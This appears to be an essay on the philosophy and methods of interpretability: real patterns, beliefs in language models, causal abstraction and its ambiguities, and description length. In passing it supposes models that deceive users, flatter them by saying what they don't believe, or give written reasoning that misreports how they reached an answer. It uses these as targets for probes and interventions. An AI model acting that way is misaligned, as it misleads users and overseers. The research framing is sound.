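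The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that if talk of beliefs predicts well, the brain must contain corresponding structures, partly hidden by noise. Dennett replied with a set of pictures. He scattered black dots around five columns, most densely at the centre of each, then repeatedly picked small vertical strips of three dots and recoloured each strip to match its majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step drew a bar. A language model could likewise deceive people in a regular, predictable way even if no single internal state produces the deception.

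### Ladyman and Ross's stricter test

Suppose someone defines a "glidersquare" as a glider together with a motionless square of four cells somewhere else on the grid. Describing the grid in terms of glidersquares is much more efficient than listing every cell, so the glidersquare passes Dennett's test, but it seems a poor candidate for a real thing.

*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) quotes and criticises a stricter definition that James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in 2007. A real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data in which someone first found it. It must also encode information more efficiently than the bit map, and no physically possible device may be able to make the same predictions more efficiently by tracking another real pattern. Ladyman and Ross measure efficiency by *logical depth*, roughly how much computing it takes to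 recover the data from a compact description. The glidersquare fails because anyone who tracks the glider and the square separately can already make every prediction it supports.

The same requirement would shorten a list of mental descriptions. "Anxious" belongs on the list for a language model only if it predicts something that a simpler description, such as "apologises more after criticism", does not. If the word also predicts that the model will give up early on hard problems and ask for reassurance, it probably qualifies.

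Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, also defends higher-level causes, on grounds close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance. His example is a gas whose pressure rises because its temperature rises, whatever the individual molecules are doing.

### Beliefs, goals and thought logs

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it is raining". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to explain AI systems in these terms. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one whose goal is an earthquake.

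Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a challenge for the field. A thought logger would use facts about a system's computation, and its environment where necessary, to produce a running list of the system's attitudes. His miniature log for a chess program lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with a *credence* (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. More ambitious versions would also record which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms responsible.

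A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and we could keep adding alternatives forever. Chalmers would therefore log only the attitudes that are active at the time, or those that match a query.

Admitting any description that predicts may require only a modest number of independent kinds of internal state, even if the total number is enormous. Chalmers describes a 2024 probing method in which one probe finds names in the model's activations, another finds countries, and a third matches names to countries. Together they can read off that Greg lives in Italy. A hundred names and fifty countries allow 5,000 possible beliefs about where someone lives, but these need only 150 concepts and one way of combining them, so a researcher can admit all 5,000 without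 positing 5,000 unrelated kinds.

Nobody has yet built a general thought logger, a tool that would record what an AI system believes and wants over time. Chalmers notes that probes find only the propositions that researchers chose to look for, and that they work better for beliefs than for goals. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody expected, but these mostly correspond to concepts rather than propositions. Models that write out their reasoning produce whole sentences, but these may misreport what led to the answer.

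Unlike Dennett, Chalmers wants interpreters to use everything they can learn about a system's internals. He accepts that an explanation of a system's algorithm will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs. He still defends explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs, because a purely algorithmic account may be too complicated for anyone to follow, doesn't give the system's reasons, and may miss generalisations that hold across many different computations.

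### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare two philosophical accounts that roughly match the two sides of this dispute. Interpretationists, including Dennett, think that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and these states best explain it. Representationalists also require internal states that represent the right things and play the right causal role.

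Coding agents are some of the best evidence for the interpretationist. An agent breaks a task into parts, writes code across several files, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail. It is natural to say that the agent believes the bug is in one file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. The user supplies the goal, an agent may start each session with no memory of the last one, and its behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions that doesn't amount to a coherent set of desires. The first seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. An agent that keeps notes between sessions largely avoids the second.

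They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one set of goals to the model. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so that the one playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals about the poem that another is writing. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

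I would put more weight on the separate-agents reply if it came with a limit on how finely one may divide the agents.

If every change in behaviour can count as a new agent, the description predicts nothing about the next conversation. "Pleasing the user" has a similar weakness, because almost any reply can look like an attempt to please unless researchers say in advance what would count as evidence against that explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about desires and plans is suggestive but not decisive. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, who can study the model's internals directly.

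Linguists have had a parallel argument about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) hold that grammatical structures are real patterns in both language models and people, even if no circuit corresponds neatly to each structure.

The commentators Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman objected that this gets Dennett's example backwards. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas linguists offer tidy theories of a messy system. Futrell and Mahowald answer that belief is the better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to that belief, yet attributing beliefs to people still helps predict what they do.

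Raphaël Millière, another commentator, was sympathetic but thought that Futrell and Mahowald undersold mechanistic work, which can test in detail which algorithms a model has learned. Futrell and Mahowald agree that such work matters. Researchers have already intervened on models and found shared mechanisms for related constructions, such as questions and relative clauses in which a word like "what" or "who" belongs with a gap later in the sentence. But Futrell and Mahowald are less confident than Millière that the results will single out one algorithm. Both sides can therefore accept grammatical descriptions now and still want to know what produces the patterns.

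### Too many patterns

McAllister thinks the tests for real patterns don't exclude anything. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you choose and whatever remains when you subtract it. Oceanographers find several patterns in the same sea-level data, including a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from variations in gravity, and local differences from winds and tides. A pattern can be the subject of one study and noise in another. McAllister concludes that if any pattern corresponds to something in the world, all of them do.

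He argues that prediction can't separate the real patterns from the rest. A pattern that fits new data badly is still there, with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise is arbitrary. He thinks compression can't separate them either. Suppose a structure always produces the same pattern and other causes add noise. If those other causes change, a different pattern may compress the data best, even though the structure still produces the original one.

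But most patterns fail Dennett's test badly. If we subtract a random scatter of dots from the picture of the bars, the remainder is as irregular as the scatter, and describing both takes more bits than the original picture. McAllister's argument about changing causes is stronger, and it suggests an experiment. Researchers can hold a candidate state in a neural network fixed while they vary the prompt and the other activations. A description that keeps predicting well under many such changes is a better guide than one that fits a single set of transcripts. McAllister allows that researchers may prefer some patterns for their own purposes, and denies only that such preferences reveal what exists. Someone choosing an explanation can usually work with a ranking of patterns, without a sharp line between real and unreal ones.

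Ladyman adds that several independent methods should detect an object, a requirement the Game of Life obscures because gliders show up in only one kind of data, the grid itself. Scientists usually accept an object when it meets this requirement. The last doubters accepted atoms after very different experiments gave matching values for the number of atoms in a standard quantity of matter. A "deceptive" state would be more credible if it showed up in a model's answers, in a probe's readings and in the results of interventions.

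Another consideration is how complicated an interpretation must be to read a pattern into a system. With a complicated enough translation scheme, one could interpret the molecules in a wall as a game of chess. According to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks such cases show that compressibility alone is not enough. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system instantiates a pattern well when a short program can compute the interpretation. The wall fails this test because the program would have to contain the whole chess game. Similarly, when a very elaborate probe finds a belief in a network, the belief may come from the probe rather than the network.

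### A table that holds conversations

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its builders have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and at each step the machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and gives the next line. From the outside, its behaviour is as easy to predict as a person's. By Dennett's test it therefore seems to have beliefs, but Block thought it had no intelligence.

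Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Even if just one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So if a system of ordinary size converses well on new subjects, that is good evidence that it isn't using such a table. This doesn't refute Block, whose point was about what would follow if the machine existed. A defender of Dennett has to either accept that the table would have beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

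Interventions suggest that the condition might concern how many replies a change affects. Changing one entry in the table changes one reply, but changing a person's belief about where the Eiffel Tower is would change many. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edited state was more general than a table entry. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the state was less general than an ordinary human belief.

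In smaller networks, memorising and generalising can look the same on familiar inputs. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned modular addition. It first memorised the answers to its training examples, reaching 100% accuracy on them while doing badly on others. Much later in training, it learned a general method, did well on new examples, and lost the memorised part. Testing it only on the training examples would have missed the change. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello, but chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it. The model played those games just as well as the others.

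### Rivals that predict equally well

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but they sometimes predict different things, even about whether she will take her own life. Each is right in some of these cases and treats their own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs.

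Suppose that one account of a language model is that it wants to please the user, and another is that it wants to be accurate. Over 1,000 prompts, both predict correctly 850 times and both fail 50 times. In the remaining 100 cases, each is right 50 times, so both have a success rate of 90%. If researchers can tell in advance which account will be right, perhaps because the model defers to users only on matters of taste, they can combine the two and reach 95%. If nothing predicts which will be right, combining them brings no such improvement, and Dennett would say that both accounts describe real patterns.

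The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the differences between rival interpretations were as harmless as the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That is true of the two-feature and four-feature lists on the original twenty pictures, but not on a purple egg. Ella's interpreters can't rerun her Tuesday with one thing changed, but researchers can restart a model from the same state as often as they like and look for cases where the accounts make different predictions. This should settle many disputes about models that would stay open if they were about people. It may still leave more than one account in use, because a simpler account that makes more errors can be worth keeping alongside a complicated one that makes fewer.

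### Human words and cognitive kinds

People associate mental words with human life, so someone who hears that a model is anxious may expect the anxiety to outlast the conversation, or expect the model to want relief. Chalmers grants that the psychology of AI systems may differ greatly from ours. He suggests using *generalised* attitudes, which keep only the parts of the ordinary notion that help explain behaviour. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, since it acts to bring the room to a set temperature. He would keep as central the principle that a system with a goal tends to do what it represents as achieving that goal.

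This answers the objection but makes the description longer. A word like "anxious" can replace a long list of predictions because listeners already know what to expect from an anxious person. Each expectation that fails for a model must be listed as an exception, like a wrong dot in the picture of the bars. If there are enough exceptions, defining a new term takes fewer words than listing them.

Cognitive scientists face a similar choice about human categories such as attention and working memory. In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) argues that a category can be real without matching any one structure in the brain. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or groups of properties, with systematic causal connections to others. The connections may have exceptions, and no single mechanism needs to hold the group together. Khalidi also sees no reason to deny that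 artificial systems can belong to real kinds. His view is more permissive than requiring one neuron per concept, but he would not accept a category that merely happens to predict.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has warned against *reverse inference*, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and in 40% of other tasks, and that one task in five involves fear. Out of 100 tasks, the region will be active in 16 that involve fear and 32 that don't. So when the region is active, the task involves fear only a third of the time, even though the region is active in most tasks that involve fear. Khalidi mentions Poldrack among the critics of "blobology", the practice of matching patches of activity in brain scans to psychological capacities.

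The warning applies to a latent that someone has labelled "deception". It may be active in most deceptive replies, yet most of its activity may occur in fiction or discussions of poker. Researchers can test the label more easily than neuroscientists could, because they can run the model on millions of passages, count how often the label is right, and then change the latent to see what happens. But human brains develop in broadly similar ways, so a category that works for one person is a reasonable guess for the next, whereas a category that works for one language model may need retesting after the next round of training.

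Khalidi's point about boundaries also applies to AI models. A state spread across several layers can be a legitimate kind if changing it has systematic effects. The old reason for relying on behaviour, that interpreters had little other evidence, applies least well. If "anxious" and "apologises more after criticism" predict a model's replies equally well, researchers can test which also predicts what the model will do when they alter its activations.

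## Whether causal tests single out one description

Altering a model's activations can show that a description of its states is wrong, but it is harder to show that only one description is right. Researchers usually try to do this with *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a simple algorithm counts as a description of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

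### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three whole numbers, each from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third, and the hypothesis is that the network does the same. A researcher can test this in four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables. Here the inputs are *x*, *y* and *z*, the intermediate variable is *S* = *x* + *y*, and the output is *S* + *z*.
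2. Choose a map from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. The researcher might guess that the activations at some location *L* hold *S*.
3. Perform an *interchange intervention*, which replaces a variable's value on one input with the value it takes on another. The algorithm gives 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). If *S* takes its value from (4, 5, 6) instead, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The matching swap is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) while overwriting *L* with the activations recorded on (4, 5, 6).
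4. Check whether the network also answers 12, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

One swap is weak evidence that *L* holds *x* + *y*. If *L* held *y* + *z* instead, the network would answer 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held *x* + *z*, the network would answer 10 + 2, which is 12 again. Copying from (4, 6, 9) separates the three hypotheses, because they predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively. The 1,000 possible inputs form 1,000,000 ordered pairs, few enough to test them all.

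A network could get a perfect score on all million swaps without adding the first two numbers at *L*. It could merely store *x* and *y* side by side there and add all three numbers at the end, and overwriting *L* would still produce the answer that the algorithm predicts. "The sum of the first two numbers" and "the first number, and the second number" are different lists of kinds, and both pass the test. The shorter list leaves out only what is conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense, since 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 lead to the same output. Researchers would have to intervene on smaller parts of *L* to find out whether the network has already added *x* and *y* there.

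*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition of exact abstraction. An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if two procedures give the same result for every intervention that has a translation. In the first, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates its final state into the algorithm's terms. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention into the algorithm's terms and then runs the algorithm with it.

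The simplest maps assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show that one can build any such map by ignoring some neurons, merging others into a single variable, and merging some of that variable's values. In Yablo's example of the pigeon, the last step replaces "scarlet" with "red".

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report how closely they match. The score depends on which interventions the researchers sample, and 90% on easy interventions may be weaker evidence of a match than 70% on hard ones.

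Causal tests can still rule out many descriptions. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". Probes could recover the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly all the locations examined. Swaps showed that the more accurate network, based on the language model BERT, used this information at only a few of them.

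### Searching for the right coordinates

Swapping whole neurons works only if each variable has its own neurons. Researchers therefore often use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that describes a layer's activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back to neuron activations. *Distributed alignment search* uses a rotation as the map and automatically adjusts it so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the egg and cube network, such a rotation could line up one coordinate with colour even if every neuron carried some information about both colour and shape.

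Rotating a hidden layer sometimes reveals an algorithm's variables when researchers can't match them to groups of neurons. In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched, as opposed to one of each. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers found no groups of neurons that matched this algorithm's variables, but found the variables after rotating a hidden layer.

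The search trains the map to make the test succeed, so a high score may reflect the map as well as the network. The map's contribution to the score is limited if it must be a rotation, but can be much larger if more flexible maps are allowed.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task:

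- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Each layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Some activation at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different activation, each activation identifies its input. A complicated enough map can then give each activation whatever value the algorithm's variable would have on that input. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates into some activation from which the rest of the network produces the required answer. The map then effectively implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond keeping its inputs distinct.

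In practice, the maps also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Using maps made from small reversible networks, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights.

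They also followed a 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to manage the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training began, whereas a linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance.

The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, while those who allow every map will find whatever they look for. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding it can be hard. On the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm required the network to carry a copy of the first object forward. That algorithm's score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the most flexible ones were too small.

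### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Ambiguity also appears without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost completely. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms use different intermediate states.

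Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every circuit with everything else removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. Starting from the algorithms, they tested only two candidates and looked for mappings from each one to groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

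One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activity is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron indicates that at least one input is on. If we set the threshold at 1.5, it indicates that both are. The neuron's activity alone doesn't determine which threshold is right, although later neurons may rule one out.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

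I think 45,543 overstates the number of interesting disagreements about the network. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one redundant connection. A network may also contain two working circuits at once, and then both explanations describe something real. Finally, XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little behaviour to tell the explanations apart.

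The problem also occurs beyond XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss than the circuits, because they passed the causal test perfectly and two algorithms still remained possible.

### How linear maps can join unrelated directions

The general theorem doesn't apply when the maps are restricted to linear ones, but linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map to find a variable that no competent speaker of English would use. In their made-up grammar, the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". The language model they studied, Pythia-1B, doesn't follow this rule, yet they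 found a linear map under which swapping the supposed variable pushed the model towards the plural verb.

A simplified version with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The second, *n*, controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". Both subjects are singular, so (*g*, *n*) is (−1, −1) for the man's sentence and (1, −1) for the woman's. We can also describe each state by *g* and *p*, where *p* = *g* + *n*. The man's *p* is −2 and the woman's is 0. If we copy the woman's *p* into the man's sentence and leave *g* at −1, *n* must become 1, and the verb turns plural.

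The swap reads gender from one direction and writes it into another, although the model itself never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that linear maps can produce parasite features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. Rotations can also produce them, but under stricter conditions.

What happened with the implausible rule linking gender to "is" and "are" also happened with a plausible hypothesis about arithmetic. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If the language model Llama 3.1 8B does the same, then replacing its carry with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map found one that made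 the swaps work.

Further checks suggested that the model did not use the carry signal. One direction in the new coordinates separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a second direction, at right angles to the first, changed the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing two random directions. The researchers could even use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten.

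The small drop is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result also does not show that Llama lacks a carry variable, since it might store one in a form that no linear map can reach. A failed search is evidence only against the kinds of map that researchers tried.

### Mechanisms that researchers worked out by hand

Researchers have a better chance of finding the actual mechanism in small networks trained on modular addition, because they can study the weights directly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network represented each number using sines and cosines, which place the number at a point on a circle. The network used several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

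Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can use such circles in at least two ways, which they called the *clock* and the *pizza*. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 2, and 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. A clock network in effect adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. A pizza network instead averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°.

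The two methods differ when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9, for example, is the centre, which has no direction, so a pizza network cannot use that circle for this pair and has to rely on other circles. Adding the angles works equally well for every pair. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the strength of the network's answer depends on the gap between the two numbers.

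An algorithm described only by the position of each number and the position of the answer would fit both types of network. It would pass a causal test on those variables without capturing the difference between the networks. Identifying which pairs are difficult for a network would require more kinds of state than identifying only the answer.

It remained unclear how a layer of simple neurons could double an angle. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained this in networks of the pizza type as an approximation to an integral. Let *θ* be the direction of the midpoint and *γ* the angle of a possible answer. Each neuron has its own offset *φ* and is active to the extent that cos(*θ* + *φ*) is above zero. The next weights multiply its activity by roughly cos(*γ* + 2*φ*) and add up the results. With enough evenly spread neurons, the sum approaches

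∫ max(0, cos(*θ* + *φ*)) cos(*γ* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(2*θ* − *γ*),

where the integral runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest when *γ* is twice *θ*, so the correct answer gets the most support.

The integral account adds detail to the claim about circles without overturning it. To find it, researchers had to look at how the individual neurons contributed, because they had already tried every input of the kind they were using.

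Anthropic researchers described a simpler case of a misleading match in 2025. They used a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to produce a layer's output from its input. The layer took the absolute value of each number it received, and one input appeared repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder devoted a latent to recognising that input and supplying a memorised answer, instead of learning to handle it one number at a time.

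Suppose the repeated input is (1, −1, 1), with the answer (1, 1, 1). Treating the numbers separately takes three active latents, whereas the memorised answer takes one, so training for sparse activity favours memorisation. Both methods give the same output for this input. But if the first number rises to 1.1, the layer's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), while a latent that supplies (1, 1, 1) can only make all three numbers larger or smaller together. Small changes to a familiar input can therefore reveal a wrong mechanism that gives the right output for the original input.

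### Asking an explanation to cover new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result about unrestricted maps but deny that it ruins causal abstraction. They compare the result to older philosophical arguments, such as the argument that the molecules of a wall can be interpreted as a game of chess. On their view, a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the algorithm explains little about the network.

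Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The circuit checks whether the first pair match, and it separately works out the final answer from all four objects at once. It never checks the second pair separately, but the result for the first pair and the final answer together determine the result for the second. A reversible map can therefore present the circuit as if it contained a variable for whether the second pair match. Anyone using the map could predict the effect of every intervention on that variable, although some of those interventions would involve rewiring the circuit.

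Geiger and colleagues suggest that this description is unlikely to work on new cases. If a child compares the second pair as a separate step and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child fails, the state we had called "the second pair match" was at most about the objects in the original test. The same standard applies to networks, and Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task.

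The maps that matched random networks do badly by this standard. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the maps' training data. This is good evidence that the maps had partly memorised the names.

Testing how well explanations generalise is less useful once researchers have tried every input. XOR has only four inputs, and the two algorithms agree on all of them. Researchers can then try finer interventions, as with the two numbers stored side by side, or test what happens when the network learns something further. Either approach may distinguish two explanations, but neither is guaranteed to.

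There is also a case for linear maps, since the next layer can probably easily use information that a simple weighted sum can recover. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, sometimes store an item's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation. No linear map separates these properly. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. In 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues saw growing evidence that models' representations go beyond simple linear ones, and recommended using more flexible maps together with checks for parasites.

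Other safeguards help, but they don't ensure that causal tests single out one description. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a score whose safeguards include assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, penalising explanations that hide a real causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass.

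### Accepting a family of explanations

A sparse kind must pass a causal test, but the XOR networks and the parasite features show that more than one list of kinds can pass. One response is to group equivalent explanations together instead of looking for a single one.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their method compares two models without first interpreting either one. It makes variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, and checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If the two models work the same way, this should happen about half the time. The score is 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the models and 0 if it always can.

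They tried it on six hand-built algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two rely on counting. With 100 variants of each, models that shared an algorithm scored high. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 when compared across families, and 0.73 and 0.92 when compared within them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

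The method could save researchers a lot of work if a small model proved equivalent to a large one. But it requires them to already know which components are irrelevant, and it measures resemblance with linear maps, so it has some of the problems it is meant to avoid.

Grouping equivalent algorithms doesn't always leave one group per network. A few of Méloux's networks had exactly one valid mapping, so they fitted only one algorithm. By Sun and Toneva's definition, that algorithm is not equivalent to any of the others, even though many other networks fit several algorithms at once.

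The number of groups also depends on how much difference one tolerates. In the test with lists of numbers, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, and 0.01 against counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva had six algorithms by a strict standard and two by a looser one.

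## Weighing the number of kinds against accuracy

One way to decide how much difference to tolerate is to penalise each extra kind and include it only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. This requires deciding what to count.

### Types, instances, parameters and length

An explanation can be simplified by reducing the number of types of state, instances of those types or free parameters, or by shortening it, but reducing one of these can increase another. The two-feature account of the eggs and cubes has the fewest types, but the lookup table has half as many instances. If the layer contains 1,000 numbers, the two-feature account has 2,000 free parameters (the numbers in *u* and *v*) and the lookup table has 20,000. Training for sparse activity penalises only instances, so it does not discourage extra latents if few of them are active at once.

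Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn in *Evaluating Explanations* that, when counting types, it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a very complicated entity counts the same as a simple one.

Preferring fewer kinds of state can lead to the truth when the shorter list makes the evidence more probable. The philosopher Elliott Sober has defended parsimony on this ground. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests and mentions the law in 10% of its replies. One state, active on 10% of requests, might produce both behaviours, or two independent states might produce one each. The first hypothesis gives a reply that both refuses and mentions the law a probability of 0.1, and the second gives it 0.01, so each such reply favours the single state by ten to one. But one refusal that doesn't mention the law would refute the simplest version of the one-state hypothesis, so evidence can also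 favour the longer list.

The case for fewer free parameters rests on *overfitting*, which happens when a flexible explanation fits chance features of the sample and then predicts new data badly. Sober discusses a criterion by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the number of free parameters from the log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of the data's probability under the explanation). The lookup table has 18,000 extra parameters, so it scores higher than the simpler explanation only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 18,000.

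This argument is somewhat weaker for neural networks. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers already have an exact description of the network, with no random noise. They therefore propose setting a minimum accuracy first and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it. Researchers can still overfit, though, because they look at only a sample of the inputs.

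Having few active instances is mainly a convenience for the reader, who has to read every active entry to understand one activation. Length is more useful for comparing explanations because it measures types, instances and errors in the same unit.

### A price in bits

The *minimum description length* principle favours the explanation that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. Imagine sending a layer's activations on *N* images to a colleague, who has to rebuild them to an agreed precision. The length of the message is

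dictionary + *N* × (which entries apply + residual).

The sender describes each kind of state once, in the dictionary. For every image, the sender lists which entries apply and corrects any remaining errors. If entries can be active to different degrees, the message must also include their strengths. Dennett's description of the black bars has the same form.

The following numbers are invented. The model sees each of the twenty pictures equally often, and each dictionary entry takes 100 bits. Two binary features take 2 bits per picture and leave a residual of 3 bits for details such as fur. The lookup table takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits per picture and leaves no residual.

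| | Two features | Twenty-entry lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 200 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Each image | 2 + 3 = 5 bits | 4.32 + 0 = 4.32 bits |
| Total for 1,000 images | 5,200 bits | 6,322 bits |
| Total for 10,000 images | 50,200 bits | about 45,200 bits |

Using two kinds takes fewer bits in total for 1,000 images, but using twenty takes fewer for 10,000. The lookup table starts with 1,800 more bits than the two features but needs 0.68 fewer bits per image, so its total becomes smaller after about 2,650 images.

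The required precision also matters. If the colleague doesn't need to know about fur, the two-feature account can drop its residual. It then takes 2 bits per image and is shorter than the lookup table however many images there are.

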